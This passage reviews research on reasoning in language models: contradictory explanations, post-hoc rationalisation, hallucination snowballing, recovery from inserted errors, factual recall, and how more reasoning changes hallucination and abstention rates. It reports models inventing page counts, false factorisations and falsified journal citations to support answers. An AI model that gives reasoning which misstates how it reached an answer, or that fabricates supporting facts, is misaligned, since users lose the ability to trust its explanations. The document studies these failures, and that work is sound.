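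To find explanations that contradict each other, Camburu and colleagues wrote statements that contradicted each of a network's explanations, for example by deleting the word "not". They trained a second network to work backwards from an explanation to a sentence that might produce it. They then gave the original network the sentence it produced for each contradictory statement, and checked whether the original network generated that statement word for word as its explanation.

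The search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. In a sample of 100, 82% came from realistic sentences. At that rate, about 443 of the pairs were realistic, which is a success rate of 4.5% across 9,824 test examples. That figure is a poor measure of how often the network contradicted itself in ordinary use, because the search was designed to find failures. The search also missed any contradiction worded differently from those it looked for. The researchers found no contradictions when they looked by hand.

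Camburu and colleagues give two possible causes for a pair of contradictory explanations. Either at least one explanation doesn't describe how the model decided, or the model decided badly in at least one case. Suppose a model says there is a dog in a picture when asked about animals, but says there is no dog when asked about huskies. It may have detected the dog only the first time, in which case both explanations are faithful. For the network they tested, bad decisions seem the more likely cause, because a separate component chose each verdict from the explanation alone.

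### The same answer to opposite questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found similar contradictions using ordinary questions. They asked models whether X exceeds Y and, in a separate conversation, whether Y exceeds X, so one answer should be yes and the other no. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions about 29 kinds of fact, such as film release dates, book lengths and the locations of US counties, and avoided very famous subjects. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step before each answer.

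In one pair of questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro changed a book's page count to support its answer. When asked whether Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* is longer than Mark Z. Danielewski's *House of Leaves*, it usually gave *The Great Hunt* more than 800 pages and answered yes. When asked whether *House of Leaves* is longer, it gave *The Great Hunt* around 600 pages and again answered yes. It put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages both times. A reader who saw only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect it.

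In other pairs, the argument changed instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no 126 times out of 200, often arguing that the comparison was not meaningful for places so far apart.

Arcuschin and colleagues did not count every contradictory pair as unfaithful. First, the model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Second, its answers to all questions of that type, such as which of two books is longer, had to lean towards yes or no by at least five points. Third, the question it did worse on had to be one where that lean would produce the wrong answer. The share of pairs that met all three conditions varied widely:

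| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (no chat training) | 3.25% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25% |
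| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 2 unfaithful pairs with the small thinking budget and about 12 with the large one. It more often declined to answer for lack of information when the budget was small, whereas the large budget led to a longer chain of thought that sometimes included an invented reason to answer yes or no.

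Arcuschin and colleagues call the pattern "implicit post-hoc rationalization". They propose that the wording of a question inclines the model towards yes or no, and that it then writes reasons to fit. This is most plausible when the model doesn't know the facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on, said in 25 out of 25 responses that the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and in 23 out of 25 that *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal*. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but it dated the other film sometimes before that and sometimes after. When asked directly for that film's date with thinking off, it said it didn't know. It expressed uncertainty about the dates in about a third of its chains of thought, but in none of its final responses.

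The explanations don't always fit the answers, however. An AI judge classified the unfaithful pairs and found that 94% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking involved "answer flipping", where the reasoning stays the same but the final yes or no doesn't match it. Only 14% involved changed facts. These contradictions look more like slips than rationalisations. The judge's categories are only moderately reliable, but the overall rates of unfaithfulness clearly combine different kinds of failure.

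### Whether ambiguity or chance explains the pattern

An ambiguous question can make contradictory answers reasonable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet said both that Mérida in Venezuela has a smaller area than Pavlohrad in Ukraine and that Pavlohrad has the smaller area. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that sources put Mérida's area at about 27 or 59 square kilometres, depending on the boundary used.

The researchers used GPT-4o to filter out ambiguous pairs and refined the filter over five rounds of manual checks. Rates across models fell from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%, so ambiguity had inflated the earlier results. One of the researchers reviewed a sample without seeing the filter's output and judged that about 2% of the remaining pairs were ambiguous.

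That is a small share of the questions, but nine of the 16 results in the table are below 2%. The remaining ambiguous pairs could in principle account for every contradiction in those nine results, but not for GPT-4o-mini's 13.49%. Even for the nine, the models would have to have consistently read the ambiguous pairs in the way that suited one answer.

Two further controls support the same conclusion. When models could answer "N/A" if neither yes nor no was clearly right, GPT-4o-mini's rate barely fell, to 12.81%, while ChatGPT-4o's dropped from 0.49% to 0.06%. The researchers also wrote 2,650 new pairs comparing the latitudes of places with nearly the same longitude, or the reverse, which makes "south of" or "east of" harder to misread. GPT-4o-mini still contradicted itself on 9.06% of them, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no unfaithful pairs.

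The objection that these pairs arose by chance is weaker. A model that answered at random would meet the first condition, a 50-point difference in accuracy, on about 4% of pairs. But it would almost never meet the second, because its answers to the hundreds of questions of each type would split close to evenly. The researchers also collected 100 responses per question for the eight models with the lowest rates of unfaithful pairs. On average, 76% of these models' unfaithful pairs still met the conditions, so perhaps a quarter were due to chance.

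Another possibility, which is harder to rule out, is that the wording changes which facts the model recalls. Both explanations might then accurately reflect the model's reasoning, which used 800 pages in one conversation and 600 in the other. Camburu and colleagues raised the same possibility with the dog. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that in some pairs the argument changes but the facts don't, though for a typical model these were only 18% of the unfaithful pairs. They also found that Llama 3.3 70B's internal state before it began reasoning partly predicted how far its answers would lean towards yes. This supports their account, but they accept that it doesn't establish the direction of causation, so the lean may not have caused the answers.

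### Steps that a model rejects when asked again

Arcuschin and colleagues also found contradictions between a model's reasoning and its later assessment of that reasoning. They gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, and looked for illogical steps in solutions with correct answers. One problem was to find the positive integers *n* for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its non-thinking mode, tried one set of values for *n* = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* above 1. The answer was right, but the solution contained no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step obviously invalid.

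The model could recognise the bad step when asked to judge it, so simple ignorance is a less likely explanation, though it may not have noticed the problem while writing the solution. For each of the three developers tested, the reasoning model took fewer such shortcuts than its ordinary counterpart.

### Newer models and reworded questions

Newer models still contradict themselves when the logic of a question is harder to follow. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) gave several models five versions of each of 350 logic questions. For example, "Is the ground wet?" became "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" With reasoning off, GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the original questions right, but it got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. If it had been equally accurate on every version and its errors had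 been independent, it would have got all five right for about 95% of the questions. The extra errors came mainly from versions that added or moved a negation, while changing a sentence to the passive voice made little difference.

High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's combined score on all five versions to 85.4%. The larger GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6%, because a rise from 50% to 94% on nested negations offset a fall from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". It answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 "all" and "some" questions, and Gu and Chen counted every one as an error. Asking the models to think step by step, without changing the effort setting, had almost no effect.

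## How a statement made while reasoning changes the final answer

Every sentence a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a statement made while reasoning can affect the answer whether or not it is true. In the triangle problem, if the model had given the third side as 14 cm instead of 13 cm, it would probably have added 5 + 12 + 14 and answered 31 cm instead of 30 cm, though it might have noticed the mistake and corrected it. The effect of a false statement depends on whether later steps use it and whether the model corrects it first.

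### False explanations for an early wrong answer

Giving a wrong answer first can also lead a model to write false statements. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set was about whether a number was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. The second was about whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the third was about whether any series of flights from a list of 12 one-way flights led from one city to another. The correct answer in both of these sets was always no.

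GPT-4's first token was "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time, so it usually committed to an answer before doing any working. Testing whether a number is prime or tracing a route takes many steps in sequence. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer can't solve large problems of this kind in the computation for a single token. When the model answered wrongly, it then wrote an explanation to match. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745 (which is actually 9,685). In a separate conversation, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

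Zhang and colleagues use the term "snowballing" for when an early mistake leads the model to make further false claims that it can recognise as false when asked about them separately. The table gives averages over the three sets of questions.

| Model | Wrong answers | False claims recognised when asked separately | Wrong answers with "Let's think step by step" | The same, with three questions combined into one |
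|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.1% | 67.4% | 9.4% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.4% | 87.0% | 3.9% | 56.9% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 66.7% | 93.7% | 66.9% | not tested |

The recognition rates are only limited evidence that the early answer caused the false claims. Checking a claim is often easier than producing a correct one, so a model might recognise a false claim whatever caused it. The results for prime numbers are the least convincing, because "no" was both the wrong answer to the original question and the right answer when the model was asked about a false factor. In a rerun in March 2024, GPT-4 said that 494 of the 500 primes were not prime, so it may have tended to say "no" to any question. That tendency doesn't explain the results for senators and flights, where the wrong answer was "yes".

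The effect of delaying the answer is better evidence. Adding "Let's think step by step" cut GPT-4's error rate from 83.4% to 3.9%, although it did not help Llama 2 overall. Most of GPT-4's remaining errors snowballed within the chain of thought. In one flight problem, GPT-3.5 also wrote that three flights left a city when there were two, then used the nonexistent flight in its reasoning, although it rejected that flight when asked about it separately.

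The prompt was much less effective when each question combined three of the original ones. Both GPT models got more than half of these wrong, and Zhang and colleagues found that the models had gone back to committing to answers too early. Today's reasoning models largely avoid the original problem because they write a chain of thought before answering.

Models still make mistakes while reasoning that they would not make if asked about the same point separately. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, gave two small Qwen3 models 2,500 maths problems. When an answer was wrong, a larger model found the first step that caused the error. If the step contained a false fact or a miscalculation, the larger model turned it into a separate question. Qwen3-4B-Instruct answered this question correctly in 68% of the cases where its original answer was wrong, or 59% with a different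 model as the judge.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the surrounding reasoning misled the model in these cases. That is probably true of some, but asking the question separately also gave the model a second attempt. In one of their examples, a related model correctly listed the divisors of 220 smaller than 220, but added them up to 304 instead of 284. An error like that could be random, and a second attempt would often correct it whatever the context.

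### A simple model of how errors add up

Suppose a chain of thought contains 20 statements, each with a 98% chance of being true, and a single false one makes the final answer wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 statements are true is 67% (0.98²⁰). If the model corrects half of its errors, each statement has a 99% chance of ending up true, and that probability rises to 82% (0.99²⁰).

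*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model to calculate how many steps a task can have before the chance of an error-free result falls to a given level. If each step is right with probability *p* and the required chance of success is *s*, the number of steps is ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*). For an even chance of success, that is about 34 steps at 98% accuracy and 69 at 99%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete with the same chance of success.

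The mathematical model helps explain why small error rates matter in long chains, but in real reasoning, errors are not independent, language models correct some of them, and many false statements do not affect the answer.

Sinha and colleagues found that a model's earlier errors can make later ones more likely. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and had them keep a running total over many turns. At each turn, the prompt named a word, and the model added that word's number to the total. The researchers then edited the conversation history to make some of the model's earlier totals wrong. The more wrong totals the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though it only had to update the previous total correctly, whether or not that total was right.

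Larger models were still susceptible to mistakes in their earlier answers, but Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were not, even when every earlier total was wrong. One possible reason is that the software removed the thinking from earlier turns, and the models worked out each new total without referring to their old answers. If so, the result shows only that a reasoning model can ignore mistakes in earlier answers, not mistakes earlier in the same chain of thought. Errors within a chain can also cluster because a model repeats a flawed argument or, in longer reasoning, keeps looking for support for its first guess.

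### When models correct a false step

Models are often worse at correcting errors in their own output than errors in text from someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handled the same error in both settings. The "blind spot", a measure of how far they failed to correct their own errors, averaged 64.5%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that the models were able to correct many of these errors but did not do so without a prompt.

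In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata took correct chains of thought from nine reasoning models and changed them at points between 10% and 90% of the way through, sometimes by inserting a false statement. One problem asked for a two-digit number that satisfied a condition about placing a 5 in front of it, and the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying any two-digit number by nine. Each model then continued from its altered chain eight times.

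In most conditions, the models still got nearly all the problems right in at least five of the eight attempts. Larger models recovered more often, and changes early in the chain did more damage. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check" seemed to help. When the researchers paraphrased the whole chain without changing its meaning, the models expressed less doubt and became less accurate. Recovery could also require much more text, and some of the changes more than tripled the length of the chain.

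These results probably overstate how well models recover in ordinary use, because the researchers used only problems that all nine models had already solved, and the reasoning before the inserted statement was correct. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues ran a harder test. They inserted whole chains of thought that led to wrong answers, written by a much weaker model, into the reasoning of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy fell sharply. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped, but the models still did much worse than when they solved the problem from scratch.

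The two studies are compatible. A model can often reject one false sentence when the steps around it are sound, but if all the preceding text supports a wrong answer, that text contains nothing that would lead it to the right one. A model's own early mistakes probably fall between these two cases.

The effect of a false statement also depends on the size of the model. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the opening steps of correct solutions to simple maths problems, with one equation changed to give a wrong result, such as 9 × 4 = 15. The smallest models lost 50–60% of their accuracy, while the largest lost far less.

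Many false statements do no harm because the answer doesn't depend on them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found 24 chains of thought, out of 237, that contained an error but reached the right answer. In eight, the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an approach it didn't use. Seven had an error in a side claim, and another seven had a numerical or algebraic error that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two gave a seriously flawed argument for the correct answer. The simple model would have wrongly counted these cases as failures.

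### How reasoning helps a model recall facts

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning helps models answer questions such as who wrote a particular book. Why it helps is less obvious here than in a maths problem, because the model either has the fact in its weights or it doesn't, and no deduction is needed.

The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, all of which can run with reasoning on or off. Switching reasoning on or off leaves the weights, and therefore the stored facts, unchanged. Without access to search, the models were asked 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which are built from simple templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?".

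The researchers mainly measured whether at least one of several answers to the same question was right, varying the number of answers from one to 100. Reasoning improved this score for every model on both sets of questions, and it nearly doubled some of Qwen3-32B's scores on SimpleQA-Verified. The improvement often persisted or grew as the number of answers increased. This suggests that reasoning made likely answers more likely and also helped the model produce some facts that it would hardly ever produce otherwise.

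About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact. The others did not benefit more from reasoning, although they were too few to rule out a difference. Breaking questions into parts therefore can't explain most of the gain. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to test two other explanations.

One is that writing more tokens gives the network more computation before it has to answer, whatever the tokens say. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. Accuracy on a single answer rose substantially:

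| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row leaves out 25 of the SimpleQA-Verified questions and 39 of the EntityQuestions ones, so the comparison is rough. Still, meaningless filler text seems to have provided most of the benefit when the model gave only one answer. When the model gave many answers and any correct one counted, real reasoning did better than any amount of filler. On SimpleQA-Verified, filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, but more than that made the results worse.

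The model might also have done better because training had accustomed it to answering with reasoning on. The researchers checked this by turning reasoning on but writing "Let me think." only once. This worked less well than repeating the phrase, so the extra length mattered. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had found no benefit from a row of dots, but their models had not been trained to reason at length. Newer models may have learned to use the extra tokens.

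In one example, the model had to give the year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. Its answer was 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning. The reasoning only restated the question and planned a search that the model could not run, and repeated filler also produced 2018. The written reasoning therefore can't explain how the model found the answer, though writing it seems to have helped.

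The other explanation is that recalling related facts makes the right answer easier to recall, which Gekhman and colleagues call "factual priming". They extracted the facts from each chain of thought and removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They gave the model the remaining facts either as extra context with reasoning off or in place of its own reasoning with reasoning on. For comparison, they supplied meaningless text of the same length.

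The facts worked much better than the meaningless text in both versions. On EntityQuestions, replacing the full reasoning with a short list of facts worked just as well and took far less computation. For instance, when asked to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model gave a wrong name. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered correctly when given the list without the statement that Birendra was the tenth, but when given meaningless text, it named the seventh king.

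The remaining facts might still have hinted at the answer, so the researchers ran a stricter version that removed every fact mentioning the answer. This reduced the benefit, but the facts still did considerably better than the meaningless text. Together, these experiments are good evidence that both extra computation and recalled facts improve answers, because the researchers changed one while holding the other roughly constant.

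### When the recalled facts are false

If true facts can lead a model to the right answer, false ones may lead it away. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer each question 100 times with reasoning on, then used the same model with web search to check every fact in its chains of thought. They discarded chains that contained no facts or had facts that could not be checked, and compared the rest:

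| | Correct answers when all facts were true | Correct answers when at least one fact was false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

These gaps exaggerate the effect of false facts because hard questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, whether or not its reasoning contains false facts. If 80 of 100 chains for the easy question are free of false facts, but only 20 of 100 for the hard one, then across all 200 chains, 74% of those without false facts reach the correct answer, compared with 26% of those with them.

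Gekhman and colleagues dealt with this by comparing chains that contained a false fact with chains for the same question that did not. They used only questions with at least ten chains of each kind, and left out those that the model always or never got right. For each question, they plotted the share of correct answers among chains with a false fact against the share among chains without one. If false facts were unrelated to whether the answer was correct, the fitted line should have a slope of about 1. The slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

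If the line passes close to the origin, a slope of 0.84 means that a question answered correctly in 50% of the chains without a false fact would be answered correctly in about 42% of the chains with one. This gap is much smaller than the one in the pooled results, so question difficulty probably explains most of the pooled gap. Even the smaller gap may be an overestimate, because some points rest on as few as ten chains, and random variation in the share on the horizontal axis pulls a fitted slope below 1 even if there is no real effect.

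The checker may also have counted some true but obscure facts as false, because it was told to call a fact incorrect if it found no evidence for it. The researchers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked by hand, but that is a small sample.

Comparing chains for the same question still can't prove that a false statement caused a wrong answer, because one early misunderstanding might cause both. For example, a model that confuses two people with the same name may write false statements about the person in the question and then give the wrong date of birth. The answer could also cause the false statement, as in snowballing, if the model has in effect settled on an answer and writes statements to fit it. Yu and colleagues similarly note that when an error reappears later in a chain, the repetition alone doesn't show that the later steps depended on the original error.

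To show that a fact stated during reasoning affects the final answer, a researcher would have to change that fact and keep everything before it the same. Von Recum and colleagues inserted false statements this way and found that the models usually recovered, but they tested maths, science and logic problems rather than questions of recall. A model can check a calculation by redoing it, but has no comparable way to check a remembered date without search. False facts may therefore do more damage on questions like Gekhman and colleagues' than those results suggest.

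Choosing chains with true facts did improve accuracy, whatever the cause. Gekhman and colleagues worked out how often Gemini 2.5 Flash would have been right if it had used only some of its 100 chains for each question:

| Chains used | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that contained facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those in which all the facts were true | 31.3% | 59.8% |

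Choosing chains with true facts added only 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points to the gains from choosing chains that contained any facts, true or false. The method is also impractical as it stands, because a system that can search the web to check every fact could usually search for the answer instead. Checking facts makes more sense during training, and the researchers suggest rewarding models for true intermediate facts.

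### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact only if the fact is in its weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many facts are in the weights but hard to retrieve. They tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to that fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact, without reasoning. They counted the fact as stored if most of the model's answers to either task were right. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the Wikipedia text. Two followed the order of the text, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first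 gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted the fact as recalled if most of the model's answers to each of the four questions were right.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without reasoning, and 11–12% with it. Across models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not otherwise recall, and at most 20% of those it did not seem to have stored. This supports the view that reasoning mainly retrieves existing knowledge.

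The tests may make the gap between storage and recall look larger, since a model had to pass only one of two tasks to show that it had stored a fact, but four out of four to show that it could recall it. The Wikipedia text may also have helped models guess some answers. But Calderon and colleagues found other signs that recall was the main difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% from the most visited. Without reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited. Reasoning helped most with facts from rarely visited pages.

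The pattern was similar for reversed questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when questions followed the original order and 74% when they were reversed. In multiple-choice tests, where the models only had to recognise the right answer, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine. This suggests the models had stored the connection in both directions but had trouble recalling it in one.

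These results agree with those of Gekhman and colleagues, but the two papers share two authors, so they are not fully independent. Better recall doesn't by itself show that a model hallucinates less, because both sets of results are mainly counts of right answers, and the model may also be guessing more often.

The kind of reasoning seems to matter as well. Calderon and colleagues asked each question eight times and measured how often the answers were right. For models trained to reason, turning reasoning on made it more likely that at least one answer was right and also that nearly all of them were. The Gemma 3 models had no such training, so the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. This made the larger ones more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to be right consistently, perhaps because the prompt mainly made their answers more varied. GPT-4.1, which also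 relied on a prompt, improved modestly on both measures. The models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't show that training to reason caused the difference.

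## What happens when step-by-step reasoning is switched on or made longer

Gekhman and colleagues showed that reasoning improves a model's recall, but they mainly counted correct answers. Other researchers have counted hallucinations in the same kind of comparison, where the model stays fixed and only the amount of reasoning changes.

When models reason more, hallucination rates rise in some tests and fall in others, sometimes for the same model. Much of the difference comes from how often the model answers instead of declining.

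### Turning reasoning on

Two medical papers seem to contradict each other on whether chain-of-thought prompting helps. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, found that a chain-of-thought prompt reduced hallucination. On Med-HALT, a test of medical hallucination, recent models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash already did well without the prompt and made moderate, consistent gains with it. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, found that a similar prompt lowered the scores of 82 of 95 models.

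Wu and colleagues tested models on 87 tasks drawn from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Some tasks required a diagnosis, and others required finding specific facts in a long, messy note. The researchers used one prompt to get only the final answer and another to have the model work step by step first. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o's average score fell from 44.2 to 40.7 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 44.8 to 43.3. Weaker models generally lost more. Thirteen models improved, none by more than 2.2 points.

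These scores average accuracy, success at extracting facts and overlap in wording with a reference answer. They don't measure hallucination, because a model can also lose points by leaving something out or phrasing it differently. Wu and colleagues looked for hallucinations only inside the chains of thought. On three of the harder tasks, an AI judge found them in 7.7% of GPT-4o's chains and 27.5% of those from Me-LLaMA-70B, a medical model. In some cases, the model treated a patient's past illness as current. There is no matching count for answers given without reasoning, so these figures can't show whether the prompt made hallucination more common. The two papers are therefore compatible.

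The step-by-step prompt lowered scores most on the questions with the longest chains of thought. GPT-4o's scores fell by about 5% on the questions with its shortest chains and by about 15% on those with its longest. Its scores without reasoning dropped much less from the shortest-chain questions to the longest-chain ones, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. But misreading a note may also lead a model to write more, in which case the confusion would be causing the longer chains.

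Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, directly counted invented facts in a task that didn't let the models abstain. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had to list ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics and fill in every field. This was hard because much of the best-known work on these topics appeared at conferences. Students then searched for each reference on Google Scholar. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off completely, so "off" means its lowest setting.

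| Share of 250 references | GPT-5.2: reasoning off / on | Gemini 3 Flash: reasoning off / on |
|---|---|---|
| Real paper, openly listed as a conference paper or preprint | 74.8% / 13.2% | 66.0% / 26.0% |
| Real paper, falsely listed as a journal article | 4.8% / 10.8% | 6.8% / 12.8% |
| No such paper | 8.0% / 10.8% | 6.0% / 12.0% |
| The rest: real journal articles, some with minor errors | 12.4% / 65.2% | 21.2% / 49.2% |

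With reasoning on, the models much less often ignored the request for journal articles, but they falsified more references. One model cited Autoformer, a NeurIPS conference paper, as an IEEE journal article with a made-up volume and page numbers. Niimi concludes that reasoning replaces honest rule-breaking with distortions that are harder to detect.

That is true of the raw counts, but the last row of the table shows that reasoning also made the models far better at the task. The share of references presented as journal articles that were falsified or invented fell from about 51% to 25% for GPT-5.2 and from about 38% to 34% for Gemini. Reasoning would therefore help someone who needs journal articles, but give slightly worse results to someone who only needs the papers to exist, although GPT-5.2's rise from 20 invented papers to 27 could easily be chance.

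### Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Zhao and colleagues compared six models with thinking on and off. The table gives their results on SimpleQA, the original version of SimpleQA-Verified. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Model | Right: off / on | Wrong: off / on | Unanswered: off / on | Share of attempts that were wrong: off / on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% / 41.4% | 24.5% / 14.9% | 55.4% / 43.7% | 55% / 26% |
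| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% / 22.1% | 82.4% / 40.6% | 2.6% / 37.3% | 85% / 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% / 22.4% | 29.1% / 48.1% | 58.3% / 29.5% | 70% / 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% / 25.9% | 37.5% / 46.3% | 39.5% / 27.8% | 62% / 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% / 3.3% | 77.1% / 30.0% | 19.1% / 66.7% | 95% / 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% / 3.4% | 48.6% / 33.1% | 47.4% / 63.5% | 92% / 91% |

Turning on thinking made the two GPT-5 models clearly more reliable when they answered. For the other four models, the share of attempts that were wrong changed by at most five percentage points, but the number of attempts changed a lot. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted many more questions and hallucinated more. Qwen3-8B attempted far fewer and hallucinated less, but its accuracy also fell slightly.

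Thinking helped more on FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. All six models became more accurate, and GPT-5 went from 14.6% to 64.9%. GPT-5's hallucination ratio also rose, from 10.4% to 15.4%, because it attempted many more questions with thinking on. Without thinking, it had left 75% of them unanswered. Across the two sets of questions, thinking lowered the hallucination ratio in eight comparisons and raised it in four.

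Zhao and colleagues therefore accept that some thinking can be better than none. Their main finding is that further thinking usually adds little.

### Making the reasoning longer

They tested 14 reasoning models, all released in 2025, and lengthened the reasoning in three ways:

- **Reasoning effort:** GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, gpt-oss-20b and Grok-3 mini have settings such as low, medium and high.
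- **Thinking budget:** Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a number of tokens to spend on thinking.
- **Budget forcing:** When one of three small DeepSeek-R1 models or two Qwen3 models tried to stop reasoning, the software added the word "Wait", up to 12 times.

The models answered 800 questions from SimpleQA, 824 from FRAMES and 600 from FACTS Parametric, whose questions resemble what people type into search engines ("highest hockey stadium in india"). They had no access to search. The prompt told most of them to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". With this instruction, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 80% of the questions, so the researchers removed it for those two. Another language model graded the answers, and human annotators disagreed with it on only two of 300.

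Accuracy barely changed for most models. For example, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, with no clear gain in accuracy. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3–5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but no more at high effort. The two Gemini models gained over six points on SimpleQA as their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but mainly because the smallest budgets had cut their reasoning short.

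Hallucination often increased. On SimpleQA, the hallucination ratio rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. It fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and more than 12 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Most of the other models showed no consistent trend.

Whether more reasoning appears to reduce or increase hallucination can depend on the starting point. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's hallucination ratio fell from 82.4% with almost no reasoning to 40.6% with about 300 tokens of reasoning, then rose to more than 55% with about 3,300 tokens.

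### Willingness to answer

To find out why hallucination changed, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's answers at two levels of reasoning, using the questions on which it hallucinated at one level but not the other.

For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new hallucinations at high reasoning effort were on questions it had left unanswered at low effort. For Grok-3 mini, which hallucinated less at high effort, 93.1% of the avoided hallucinations became abstentions and 6.9% became correct answers. In both cases, longer reasoning mostly affected whether the model answered rather than its ability to answer correctly.

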